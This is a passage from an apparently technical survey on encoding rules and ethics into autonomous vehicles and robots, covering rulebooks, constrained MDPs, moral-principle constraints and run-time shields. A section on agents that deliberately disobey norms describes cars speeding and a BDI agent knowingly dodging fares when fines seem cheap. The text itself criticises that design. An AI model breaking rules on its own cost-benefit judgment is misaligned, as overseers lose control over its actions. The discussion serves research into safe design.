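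The function that scores violations of a rule should give worse violations higher scores. If a speed rule gives 0 for staying below 45 km/h and 1 for anything else, a car that has to exceed the limit briefly can't improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring how long the car exceeds the limit, possibly multiplied by how far it exceeds it. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still brakes as hard as it can when it cannot avoid a collision. They don't treat any outcome as infeasible, because a car may have only terrible options and still has to choose one.

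A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a *pre-order*, a ranking that may contain ties and gaps. Two rules can have the same rank, one can outrank the other, or they can be *incomparable*, meaning that the rulebook doesn't rank them against each other. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ when

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some rule } r' \text{ above } r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

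In other words, wherever $x$ does worse than $y$, it must do better on a more important rule.

Suppose the rulebook for the blocked lane ranks clearance above both other rules but leaves the line and progress incomparable. Waiting and crossing are then both better than squeezing past. They do equally well on clearance, but waiting does worse on progress and crossing does worse on the line, so the rulebook ranks neither above the other. It therefore excludes squeezing past and leaves the choice between waiting and crossing open. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage because a regulator can settle what matters most and leave the rest to developers.

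A rulebook that ranks every rule above or below every other gives the lexicographic order. Weighted sums are another special case, in which all rules have equal rank, as *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out, although someone still has to choose the weights.

Developers can refine a rulebook by ranking two incomparable rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses any of the rulebook's existing strict preferences between outcomes. A country can therefore add local customs at the bottom of an international rulebook without reversing the preferences set by the rules above them. A new law that has to outrank existing rules could reverse some of them, so engineers have to re-examine the car's earlier choices.

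### Relaxing the rules one class at a time

A rulebook ranks outcomes but does not produce them. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, built a controller that does. They sort the rules into classes, with equal priority inside a class and a strict order between classes. The controller then works as follows:

1. It looks for steering and acceleration commands that keep every rule and stay within the car's physical limits.
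2. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest class. The car may now break those rules, at a cost that grows with the violation.
3. If that fails too, it relaxes the next class alone, then the two lowest together, and continues upwards until it finds a solution.

With $N$ classes it may have to try all $2^N$ combinations. Xiao and colleagues enforce the rules with *control barrier functions*, which limit the commands at each moment so that the car cannot leave the region where a rule holds. Each time step becomes a small optimisation problem that usually takes less than 0.01 seconds to solve. However, a full attempt covers the whole drive, and the controller requires the future positions of every pedestrian and vehicle. An extended version, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), adds a controller that uses only information from within sensor range and replans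 during the drive.

In the tests, clearance from pedestrians ranked above staying in lane, and minimum speed came last. The simulated car faced three scenes, each with one moving vehicle:

| Scene | Classes relaxed | Minimum-speed violation | Lane violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parked car, one pedestrian | Speed | 0.539 | 0 |
| Two parked cars, two pedestrians | Speed | 0.646 | 0 |
| The same | Speed and lane | 0.111 | 0.124 |
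| One parked car, two pedestrians, one just getting out of it | Speed | The car stops | 0 |
| The same | Speed and lane | 0.359 | 0.058 |

The last scene resembles the blocked lane. The controller stopped the car behind the parked one, as the stated priorities required. Xiao and colleagues commented that this might not be desirable, so they overrode their own priorities by relaxing the lane rule as well, and obtained a path round the obstacle. An order of priorities that looks obvious on paper may need testing in many scenes before anyone knows whether they agree with it.

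### Turning the order into a single number

To avoid trying up to $2^N$ combinations, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, turn the whole hierarchy into one reward. Let $\rho_i$ be positive if a plan keeps rule $i$ and negative if it breaks it, with rule 1 the most important of $N$. The reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( a^{N-i+1}\,\mathrm{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{\rho_i}{N} \right), \qquad a > 2,$$

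where $\mathrm{step}$ is 1 if the plan keeps the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and each $\rho_i$ lies between $-a/2$ and $a/2$. With three rules and $a = 2.01$, keeping the first earns 8.12, the second 4.04 and the third 2.01. The second and third together earn 6.05, and the averages in the last term can differ by at most 2.01, so nothing can make up for breaking the first rule.

At the blocked lane, with the line rule ranked above the progress rule, waiting scores about 12.2, crossing about 8.1 and squeezing past about 6.1. The large terms in the score depend only on whether a plan breaks each rule. The severity of a violation affects only the small average term, where a good score on one rule can offset a bad score on another.

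The planner builds a tree of 7,776 rough manoeuvres, picks the one with the highest reward, and then improves it through ten small adjustments. These adjustments need a smooth reward function, so Veer and colleagues replace the step function in the reward with a steep curve. Their proof that the reward preserves the ranking covers the version with the step function, and they cannot guarantee that the planner finds the best plan.

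They tested it in six simulated scenes, assuming that the planner knew how the other vehicles would move. When a stationary car blocked the lane and there was no time to stop, the planner crossed the dashed line if the next lane had a gap and used the shoulder if it did not. When there was time to stop, it stopped, because the minimum-speed rule ranked below the rules against crossing either line. Planning took about 0.1 seconds on average and never more than 0.133 seconds. For the two intersection scenes, the engineers added a stop-sign rule and changed no other settings. Adding a rule to a planner like this is much less work than recomputing a controller for every state of a model.

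Halder and colleagues preserve more information about the size of each violation. They round the scores to a limited number of levels and write them as consecutive digits of one number, with the most important rule first. They use binary digits, but the example here uses decimal ones. In the order clearance, line, progress, the three plans become 009, 031 and 200, and waiting has the smallest number. With progress second, they become 090, 013 and 200, and crossing has the smallest. An ordinary optimiser can then follow a strict order by minimising one number. Rounding also turns many trivial differences into ties, so a tyre touching the line need not outweigh an hour's delay. However, two nearly equal scores can still round to different levels.

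Their example of a broken-down vehicle also uses a better lane rule, which depends on whether the car eventually returns to its lane. The best path therefore passes the vehicle and then moves back. A path that makes the most progress but stays in the other lane is worse.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, returned to weights to gain speed. Their controller sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) whose weights differ by orders of magnitude. It plans three seconds ahead, ten times a second, and logs how far it relaxed each rule so that engineers can review this later. The median computation took 28 milliseconds and the slowest took 104, slightly over the 100 available.

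Hajieghrary and colleagues state that their weights only bias the car towards the right priorities. A large enough gain in comfort or efficiency can still outweigh a safety violation, and even collision avoidance is a soft rule. The controller also squares each violation before weighting it, so very small violations add almost no penalty.

In 150 simulated scenes based on recorded traffic, the controller kept the safety and traffic rules about as often as a replay of the human drivers did, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points over sixteen rules. However, compliance fell by 2.9 points for staying off surfaces that a car cannot drive on and by 2.3 points for the speed limit, mostly in scenes where the car departed furthest from the human's route. These losses matter more than the average suggests because a planner has to make its own decisions in those scenes.

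All these planners score a plan as if its outcome were known. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes. Describing these requires probabilities, which the next section covers.

### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues think national regulations should ideally set the priorities after public debate, and developers should rank whatever the regulations leave open. In the blocked-lane example, a regulator who ranks only pedestrian safety leaves the developer to decide whether the car breaks the law.

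In another of their examples, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle in its lane, and swerving would take it into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook ranks the rule against collisions where the car is at fault above the rule against collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. This seems sensible if the obstacle is a box. But because the ranking is based on blame rather than harm, the same rulebook would also choose a severe crash that someone else had caused over a minor scrape for which the car was at fault. A manufacturer that pays for the crashes its cars cause has a financial interest in this ranking, which is a good reason not to let manufacturers set it alone.

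Censi and colleagues also suggest learning some priorities and thresholds from data, such as how much room drivers leave when they pass an obstacle. They argue that this cannot compromise safety as long as the safety rules keep the highest priority. That holds only if the safety rules don't depend on learned thresholds. Data on how people drive also includes their bad habits, which a regulator might not approve even if they are common.

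### Whether the law allows a planned violation

The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) mentions principled trade-offs for cases where strictly following traffic rules conflicts with safety. The parked truck is a harder case because waiting behind it is safe, and the car would break the law only to make progress.

The law already resolves some apparent conflicts between rules by making exceptions. Britain's Highway Code, for example, lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. Crossing the line is then legal, so a planner that scores it as even a partial violation is incorrect. Engineers should write such exceptions into each rule before ranking the rules.

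Where the law has no such exception, a driver may be able to plead necessity. Under German law, someone who commits a regulatory offence to avert a present danger to interests such as life, health or property does not act unlawfully if there was no other way to avert it and the protected interest substantially outweighs the one they harmed. This could cover crossing a line to avoid a child, but hardly to avoid a delay. The defence also requires the interests to be weighed in each case, whereas a manufacturer sets the car's priorities long in advance, so a court may accept the result of those priorities in one case and reject it in another.

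Official exemptions are easier to program. German traffic law frees the police and fire services from its rules when their duties urgently require it, and authorities can grant other exemptions for particular cases. The planner needs reliable information about who is using the vehicle and for what purpose, and the exemption must lapse when the mission ends. But none of these provisions gives an ordinary car a general right to break a rule because its planner rated every alternative worse.

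### Agents that choose to disobey

Some researchers on multi-agent systems think that agents should be able to break norms deliberately. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that nobody can write rules that fit every situation, so acting responsibly sometimes means disobeying one. They distinguish four kinds of intentional violation and propose a different response to each:

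| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Impose the sanction and audit the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | Record the violation but waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images that promote breast self-examination | Impose the sanction and record a call for reform |
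| Trolling | A car always speeds so that its owner can show off | Impose the sanction and ignore it as a call for reform |

Their proposal separates whether someone broke a norm from whether to punish the violation. Unlike an exception written into the rule, a waiver leaves the speed limit unchanged and the violation on record, so an authority can see how often cars exceed the limit and why.

The parked truck falls between the first two kinds. If the driver will be back in five minutes, a car that crosses the line is much like the taxi that speeds to arrive sooner. According to Slavkovik and colleagues, an agent must justify an exception by showing that obeying was not feasible, which is more plausible if the driver has abandoned the truck. A planner that scores only the expected delay doesn't distinguish these cases. A log like Hajieghrary and colleagues' can show which rule the car relaxed,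 but not whether the truck was abandoned.

Slavkovik and colleagues propose a conceptual design, which they have not tested. They assume a single set of norms and an authority that never makes mistakes, and leave appeals against its decisions to later work.

In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues program an agent to decide whether to obey each norm. In belief-desire-intention (BDI) programming, an agent picks plans for its goals based on its current beliefs. Winikoff and colleagues turn each norm into an extra goal, with separate plans for conforming and for violating, and label each plan with its consequences. The agent then chooses the plan whose consequences it ranks highest.

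In one example, an agent commuting by train is required to buy a ticket. The ticket costs 1 unit, and the expected cost of a fine, including the chance of getting caught, is 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that is lower the more it values paying for public services. With a factor of 0.5, the weighted price is 0.5, which is less than the expected fine, so the agent buys the ticket. With a factor of 2, the weighted price is 2, and the agent knowingly travels without a ticket.

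This may be a realistic model of commuters, and Winikoff and colleagues also intend such agents for social simulation. As a design for a real machine, it is seriously flawed because it treats the fine as the price of breaking the rule. The agent would dodge more fares if the railway cut ticket inspections, even though its duty to pay had not changed. Slavkovik and colleagues would classify this as direct disobedience, which they want the authority to punish. The planners for the blocked lane avoid this flaw if their scores leave out the chance of a fine, because they then weigh the violation itself, whether or not anyone is watching.

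Deliberate violation also makes perception errors more dangerous. A truck waiting at a red light can look like a parked one, and a car that is allowed to cross the centre line to pass parked trucks might pull out into oncoming traffic. A car that never crosses the line would only wait a little longer. A fleet repeats such a mistake wherever the same scene occurs. People can also exploit the exceptions, for instance by claiming a medical emergency to make a taxi go faster. Engineers can reduce these risks by requiring stronger evidence for a violation than for a lawful manoeuvre, such as several minutes without movement or confirmation from a remote operator. This works for a parked truck, but not when a child runs into the road and the car has to decide at once.

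## Computing a policy when the outcomes of actions are uncertain

The planners for the blocked lane score each plan as if its outcome were certain, but engineers often know only how likely each outcome is. A care home's robot may wake someone when it passes bedrooms at night, and a rule against taking any such risk would stop it from leaving its dock. The care home can instead limit how many times the robot wakes someone on average, and an algorithm can look for the policy that does the job best within that limit. This problem can be modelled as a *constrained* Markov decision process, which is an MDP with a count of violations (here, waking someone) and a bound on their expected total.

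### A bound on expected violations

Suppose a care-home robot fetches medicine at night by one of two routes:

| Route | Time | Probability of breaking the quiet-hours rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | 0.10 |
| 2 | 7 minutes | 0.01 |

The care home accepts an average of at most 0.04 violations per trip. If the robot takes route 1 with probability $p$, the bound requires

$$0.10\,p + 0.01\,(1-p) \leq 0.04, \quad\text{so}\quad p \leq \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

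The fastest lawful policy uses the whole allowance. It takes route 1 with probability $\tfrac{1}{3}$ and route 2 otherwise, for a mean of $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 7 = 6$ minutes. A robot that may not randomise must take route 2 on every trip, which takes 7 minutes, because always taking route 1 would exceed the bound.

In a larger model the robot makes many decisions in a row, and nobody can list all the policies. Engineers then solve a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Its unknowns are the numbers $\mu(s,a)$, which give the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$:

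$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu \geq 0}\ & \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,R(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\ & \sum_{a} \mu(s',a) = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s',\\
& \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,c(s,a) \leq B.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $d(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, $c(s,a)$ is the expected number of violations when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $B$ is the bound. The first constraint ensures that the robot acts in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$. Solvers find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

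A penalty in the reward does not have the same effect, because no penalty makes the mixed policy the only best choice. With a penalty of $\lambda$ minutes per violation, the expected time including penalties is $4 + 0.10\lambda$ for route 1 and $7 + 0.01\lambda$ for route 2. The two are equal at $\lambda \approx 33.3$, so the robot always takes route 1 below that value and always takes route 2 above it. The value is still useful for showing how the bound affects trip time, since tightening the bound by 0.01 lengthens the mean trip by $0.01 \times 33.3$ minutes, or about 20 seconds.

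The guarantee depends on accurate probabilities. If route 1 wakes someone on 15 per cent of trips, the same policy averages 0.057 violations and exceeds the bound. Small probabilities are also hard to measure, since it takes about 300 trips without a disturbance to be 95 per cent confident that the rate on route 2 is below 0.01. Changing the bound is easier, because the engineer edits one line and solves the programme again.

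### Whether the robot may randomise

The mixed policy saves a minute by choosing at random which route to take, and therefore who might be disturbed. If different people sleep along the two routes, those on route 1 suffer an average of $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0.10 \approx 0.033$ disturbances per trip and those on route 2 about 0.007, a fifth as many. A lottery is easiest to defend when it gives people with equal claims the same chance, but here the optimiser set the odds to save time.

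Engineers can add a separate bound for each group. If neither group may suffer more than 0.02 disturbances per trip, the robot can take route 1 on one trip in five, and the mean rises to 6.4 minutes. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) raises the same problem for a power plant that cannot meet demand and has to cut off a neighbourhood. A limit on total outages doesn't determine which neighbourhood loses power, but a limit for each neighbourhood restricts the outages its residents have to bear.

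*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) excludes random policies, both for simplicity and because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. A resident who asks why the robot woke her on Tuesday would learn only that a random number came up. But without random policies, patients wait longer for their medicine. For a repeated task, the robot can instead take route 1 on every third trip. This gives the same averages as choosing at random, and the care home can tell residents the schedule in advance. However, it requires a policy that remembers earlier trips, and it doesn't help with a decision that arises only once.

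### What an average leaves open

A policy that meets a bound on average can still exceed it on a single run. On nights when the robot takes route 1, the risk is 0.10, two and a half times the bound. Over a month of 30 trips, the chance of at least one violation is about 71 per cent. The average also doesn't show how violations cluster. A policy that breaks the rule once in every 25 trips has the same average as one that breaks it 40 times on one trip in a thousand. Residents might prefer the first policy if the violations are noise, but neither is acceptable if they are injuries, so engineers need a much lower bound for severe harm or a ban on any action that risks it.

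Discounting adds another distortion by giving later violations less weight. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a violation at step 50 counts only 8 per cent as much as one at the start, although it does the person the same harm. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) therefore bound the undiscounted probability that the agent ever reaches a given state. They point out that standard solutions for constrained MDPs do not solve this problem.

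### Moral principles as constraints

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), extend the idea from counting violations to ethical theories. The engineer writes a *moral principle*, a test that every policy either passes or fails, and the algorithm returns the best policy that passes. The model of the task stays separate from the ethical information, so an engineer can change one without touching the other. They encode simplified versions of three theories:

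| Theory | What the engineer supplies | Which policies pass |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | A set of forbidden states | Those with no chance of entering a forbidden state |
| Prima facie duties | Duties, a penalty for neglecting each, and a tolerance | Those whose expected total penalty stays within the tolerance |
| Virtue ethics | Records of how a moral exemplar behaved | Those that take only actions an exemplar took in the same state |

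Each test is linear in $\mu$, so it fits into the linear programme. If waking someone is a forbidden state, the first test leaves the medicine robot with no policy, since both routes carry some risk of it. The second test, with a penalty of 1 and a tolerance of 0.04, is the constrained MDP above. The third makes the robot copy the route of a considerate night nurse, but it permits no action in a situation that no exemplar has met. As Svegliato and colleagues accept, these constraints capture much less than the theories they are named after. For instance, the virtue-ethics version records the nurse's actions without the reasons for them.

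They call the loss from adding a moral principle the *price of morality*. It is the largest difference in value, over all states, between the best policy without the principle and the best policy with it. For the robot, the price of morality is 2 minutes, or 3 if it may not randomise.

They measured this loss for a simulated car on three trips across a small city. The car could drive at the speed limit or 10 mph above or below it, and each road had heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2.

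| Moral principle | Price over the three trips |
|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 15–20% |
| Also slow down in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21–28% |
| Duties to drive smoothly and carefully, tolerance 3 | 16–24% |
| The same duties, tolerance 9 | 7–19% |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21–28% |
| Copy drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 30–94% |

The percentages look high partly because the baseline is a car that speeds everywhere. The first row shows only the effect of obeying the speed limit. On one trip, the car with a tolerance of 9 drove carefully on every road except the first, where it sometimes sped. The people along that road bore the extra risk, as the residents on route 1 did.

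In a small user study, seven experts in planning and robotics programmed the car twice, once by changing its rewards and once by specifying duties. The car had to average at most one lesser violation per trip and never speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. Every expert produced an optimal policy that met these requirements when specifying duties, but most of the policies made by changing rewards were too aggressive or needlessly slow. The mean development time was 24 minutes with duties and 45 with rewards. The two-route example suggests that rewards were harder to use partly because small changes to a penalty can make a policy jump from too many violations to too few.

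### Taking other people's interests into account

A follow-up from the same year, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein), adds principles that refer to the welfare of other people. In its example, a self-driving car has the right of way where two lanes merge, and can either let another driver in or continue. For every other driver $i$, the engineer supplies a model of how well off that driver is in each state and how the car's actions change this.

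The *Golden Rule* version forbids any action that lowers some driver's expected value by more than a tolerance. The *act-utilitarian* version permits only actions for which the sum of the drivers' expected values is within a tolerance of the highest sum. It can therefore permit a large loss to one driver if the others gain enough, which the Golden Rule version would forbid.

The utilitarian test always leaves at least one policy, because some action always has the highest total, but the Golden Rule may leave none. When the researchers added a chance of an accident in some states, no policy passed with a tolerance below 0.5. They regard this as an advantage, since it gives developers a reason to stop and ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution. Having no acceptable policy is less helpful when the car is already moving and has to act.

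They also found that the price of morality does not always fall when the tolerance rises, even if the policy changes. The price depends only on the worst state, so improvements in other states do not affect it. An engineer who tunes the tolerance by watching the price could therefore miss a change in behaviour.

### Obligations derived from expected value

Constraints come from outside the robot's rewards. *Expected Act Utilitarianism* (EAU), the variant of Horty's logic for MDPs, instead derives obligations from those rewards. It unrolls the MDP into a tree of futures and gives each action $K$ at a moment $m$ the value

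$$Q(K) = \sum_{m'} \Pr(m' \mid m)\,\max_{K'} Q(K'),$$

where $m'$ ranges over the moments that may follow and $K'$ over the actions available there. As in Horty's logic, the agent ought to bring about whatever all its best actions guarantee. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas extend this from single actions to whole policies. An agent has a *strategic obligation* to ensure $\varphi$ if every optimal policy guarantees it.

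The condition $\varphi$ can contain probabilities. Their example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in gusty wind, so that each move goes as intended only 70 per cent of the time. Its designers want it to avoid a playground with high probability, for instance at least 0.75. They write this in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which puts bounds on the probability of temporal formulas:

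$$P_{\geq 0.75}\,[\neg \mathcal{F}\,\mathit{playground}].$$

The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so its optimal policy takes the shortest route. If that route enters the playground too often, EAU implies that the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground. This is an absurd account of what the drone ought to do, but it is a useful test of the drone's rewards. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas provide an algorithm that checks whether the rewards give the drone the obligations its designers intended, and another that changes the policy if they do not.

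A related difficulty arises in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025), which keeps the mission reward separate from the norm. In EAU, the norm must then come from a second, unwritten reward. But if no reward added up step by step can express the norm, someone needs a logical formula to determine which futures are best, and the second reward is unnecessary. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge this circularity, but it does not affect their algorithm. The algorithm uses only the PCTL formula, so someone who rejects utilitarianism could also use it.

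### Improving a policy one state at a time

The algorithm of Makarova and Abbas looks for a non-random policy that earns as much as possible while it satisfies a formula such as "with probability at least $\lambda$, reach the patient without waking anyone". It has four steps:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the formula.
2. For each state, compute the probability of success under the current policy.
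3. In each state, list the actions after which the probability of success is at least $\lambda$, and switch to the one with the highest value if this is an improvement.
4. Repeat until no switch helps.

There are finitely many policies and each switch must raise the value, so the search ends. However, it may end at a *local optimum*, a policy that no single switch can improve although a better one exists. Suppose the robot can take the hall or the garden, and the garden has two doors:

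| Way | Time | Probability of waking nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 7 minutes | 0.99 |
| Garden, loud door | 4 minutes | 0.90 |
| Garden, quiet door | 5 minutes | 0.97 |

Let $\lambda$ be 0.96, and let the starting policy take the hall but use the loud door if the robot is in the garden. The algorithm rejects switching only from the hall to the garden, because the robot would then use the loud door and break the bound. It also rejects switching only to the quiet door, because that makes the garden slower. The robot keeps taking 7 minutes, although making both switches would give it a lawful 5-minute trip.

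The test in step 3 does not ensure that the policy stays within the bound after every switch, although Makarova and Abbas argue that it does. The test checks the probability of success from the current state, while the norm applies to the whole trip. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.85 and the robot passes one bedroom quietly with probability 0.9 and a second with probability 0.99, so it passes both quietly with probability 0.89. A faster way past the second bedroom, with probability 0.86, passes the test but reduces the probability for the whole trip to 0.77. Engineers who use the algorithm should recompute the probability from the start before they accept a switch.

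To escape local optima, the algorithm can sometimes switch to a random permitted action. Makarova and Abbas tried this on two models, with four and six states, that were small enough to check every policy. In one test on the larger model, the algorithm without random switches stopped at a policy worth 26.03, when the best was worth 78.71. In another, where the robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazard, random switches led to the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. With unlimited steps the search would reach the best policy, but Makarova and Abbas describe this as little more than brute force.

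Part of the difficulty comes from excluding random policies. Makarova and Abbas justify this by saying that an optimal policy is often non-random, which is true of ordinary MDPs. But when there is a bound, every optimal policy may be random, as with the two routes.

### Norms that conflict

Any method that treats norms as fixed constraints fails when the norms conflict. Suppose the medicine must also arrive within five minutes on at least 96 per cent of trips. Only route 1 is fast enough, so the robot has to take it on at least 96 per cent of trips. But the quiet-hours bound allows route 1 on only a third of trips, so the linear programme has no solution.

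In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018), Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz handle such cases by writing norms as weighted LTL formulas and computing a policy for an MDP that trades off violations according to their weights. In the example, the quiet-hours rule has weight $w_q$ and the deadline has weight $w_m$. The expected total weight of violations is $0.10\,w_q$ on route 1 and $0.01\,w_q + w_m$ on route 2. The robot therefore takes route 1 unless $w_q$ is more than about 11 times $w_m$.

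Svegliato and colleagues object that this approach cannot guarantee ethical behaviour, because it uses real-valued weights to define both completing the task and complying with the norms. The objection is sound when the robot can comply with every norm. When norms conflict, no method can guarantee full compliance, but weights still let the robot choose an action. Engineers could use constraints first and turn to weights only when no policy satisfies them.

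### When moral theories disagree

The care home's staff may disagree about more than weights. One person may want the least total harm, while another thinks that some acts are wrong whatever their results. To plan under such disagreement, Kolker and colleagues adapt *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In this procedure, one imagines each way a decision could turn out and judges the decision by whether someone could then reasonably regret it.

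In one example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, Hal dies with probability 0.6 in each hour he waits, and his new supply arrives after two hours, so his chance of surviving is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If he steals the insulin at once, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. If each death counts as $-10$, waiting has an expected value of $-8.4$ and stealing has an expected value of $-5$. A utilitarian would steal, while someone with an absolute objection to theft would wait.

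The planner first discards policies that are no better than another by any theory and worse by at least one. It then treats every possible outcome of each remaining policy as an argument for that policy. An argument for another policy *attacks* it if, by some theory, the other policy has both the better outcome and the better prospects. For instance, a utilitarian can object that stealing had better prospects if Hal waits and dies, but has no such objection if he steals and dies anyway, because waiting had worse prospects. The planner multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of attacks on it and adds the results to get what Kolker and colleagues call the policy's *non-acceptability*. It picks the policy with the lowest total. Stakeholders can also rank theories, and a higher-ranked theory can then block attacks from a lower-ranked one.

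In a longer version of the story, Hal can search Carla's house and leave money. The planner was given two theories of equal rank, one that counts only Hal's welfare and one that counts only Carla's. It produced a policy in which Hal steals, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding an absolute ban on theft at the same rank raised the non-acceptability to 0.237 but did not change the decision. When Carla's welfare ranked first, Hal had to wait, since any theft put her at risk.

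Unlike planning under a moral constraint, this procedure always returns a policy if the model contains one that reaches the goal within budget. But because the procedure counts attacks, the result depends on how people divide their views into theories. If two stakeholders submit nearly the same theory under different names, their shared objections count twice, so someone has to decide which theories are distinct before the planner runs.

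The longer story has only 286 combinations of state and time, and planning took less than a tenth of a second. But the procedure compares outcomes across policies, and the number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with the length of a plan. Kolker and colleagues recommend the procedure for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

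## Blocking or correcting forbidden actions while the system runs

Synthesis suits systems that engineers build from scratch, because it computes the behaviour from a model. Many machines already have a controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can interpret or a supplier's software that changes with every update. Engineers can leave such a controller in place and add an *enforcer*, a component that checks the controller's choices at run time and alters those that break a rule. The enforcer can be much simpler than the controller. For example, an enforcer that keeps a robot out of a bedroom needs the robot's position and a floor plan, but not a model of how the controller picks a route.

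### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an early enforcer for armed military robots in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). His *ethical governor* sits between the robot's control software and its weapons. When the software proposes to fire, the governor checks the proposal against constraints from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if no constraint forbids it and at least one requires it to engage the target. The governor must then find a weapon and a way of using it that keep the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the military aim, or it blocks the attack. In one simulated test, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected the site.

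Arkin's governor has a safe default because an armed robot can always hold its fire. A care robot often has no safe default, since doing nothing may breach a duty to call for help. Arkin's governor also checks proposed actions one at a time, so it does not keep a robot out of situations in which every option is bad.

### Shields

A *shield* does look ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, designed one for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from rewards which of them pay off. Engineers compute the shield before the agent starts:

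1. They translate the safety rule into an automaton that tracks whether the agent has broken it.
2. They describe, in a second automaton, everything the environment might do that matters to the rule.
3. They combine the two into a safety game and solve it, as at the doorway. The shield is the resulting table of safe moves.

In one example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never fill up or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of inflow could fill the tank before the valve may close again. Within such limits, the agent learns to use as little energy as possible. The engineers did not know the heater's energy use,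 but they only had to model the flow of water, which gave a game with 602 states.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. It can sit before the agent and provide a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the agent and replace any unsafe action the agent chooses. The second arrangement works even with a finished agent that has no information about the shield. If the agent ranks its options, the shield can replace an unsafe action with the highest-ranked safe one instead of an arbitrary one.

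Adding a shield only after training can reduce an agent's performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained under a shield did better than agents given one only after training, on tasks such as cruise control and running an oil pump. An agent trained without a shield may learn a strategy that relies on unsafe actions, and the shield's corrections then disrupt that strategy.

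Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule, however badly it has learned, and that the shield blocks only actions that are unsafe according to the model. Both proofs assume that the model covers everything the environment can do. The construction counts any event outside the model as a win for the agent, because no one can plan for it, and the shield allows every action from then on. At the doorway, the model assumes that the patient moves at most one step per turn. If a patient runs, the shield stops protecting anyone, even though protection is then especially important. Engineers using this construction should add a fallback for when the model proves wrong, such as stopping the robot and calling a carer.

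In the experiments, each shield for the grid worlds, a simulated car and the tank took two seconds or less to compute. The shielded car never hit a wall, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering its score. The agent's only input was the screen. The shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the game's emulator, whereas a shield for a real robot has to rely on sensors.

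### Shields that allow some risk

When every action carries some risk, a strict shield blocks them all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced shields for MDPs designed to keep the agent safe with high probability. Such a shield blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action in the same state by more than a chosen factor.

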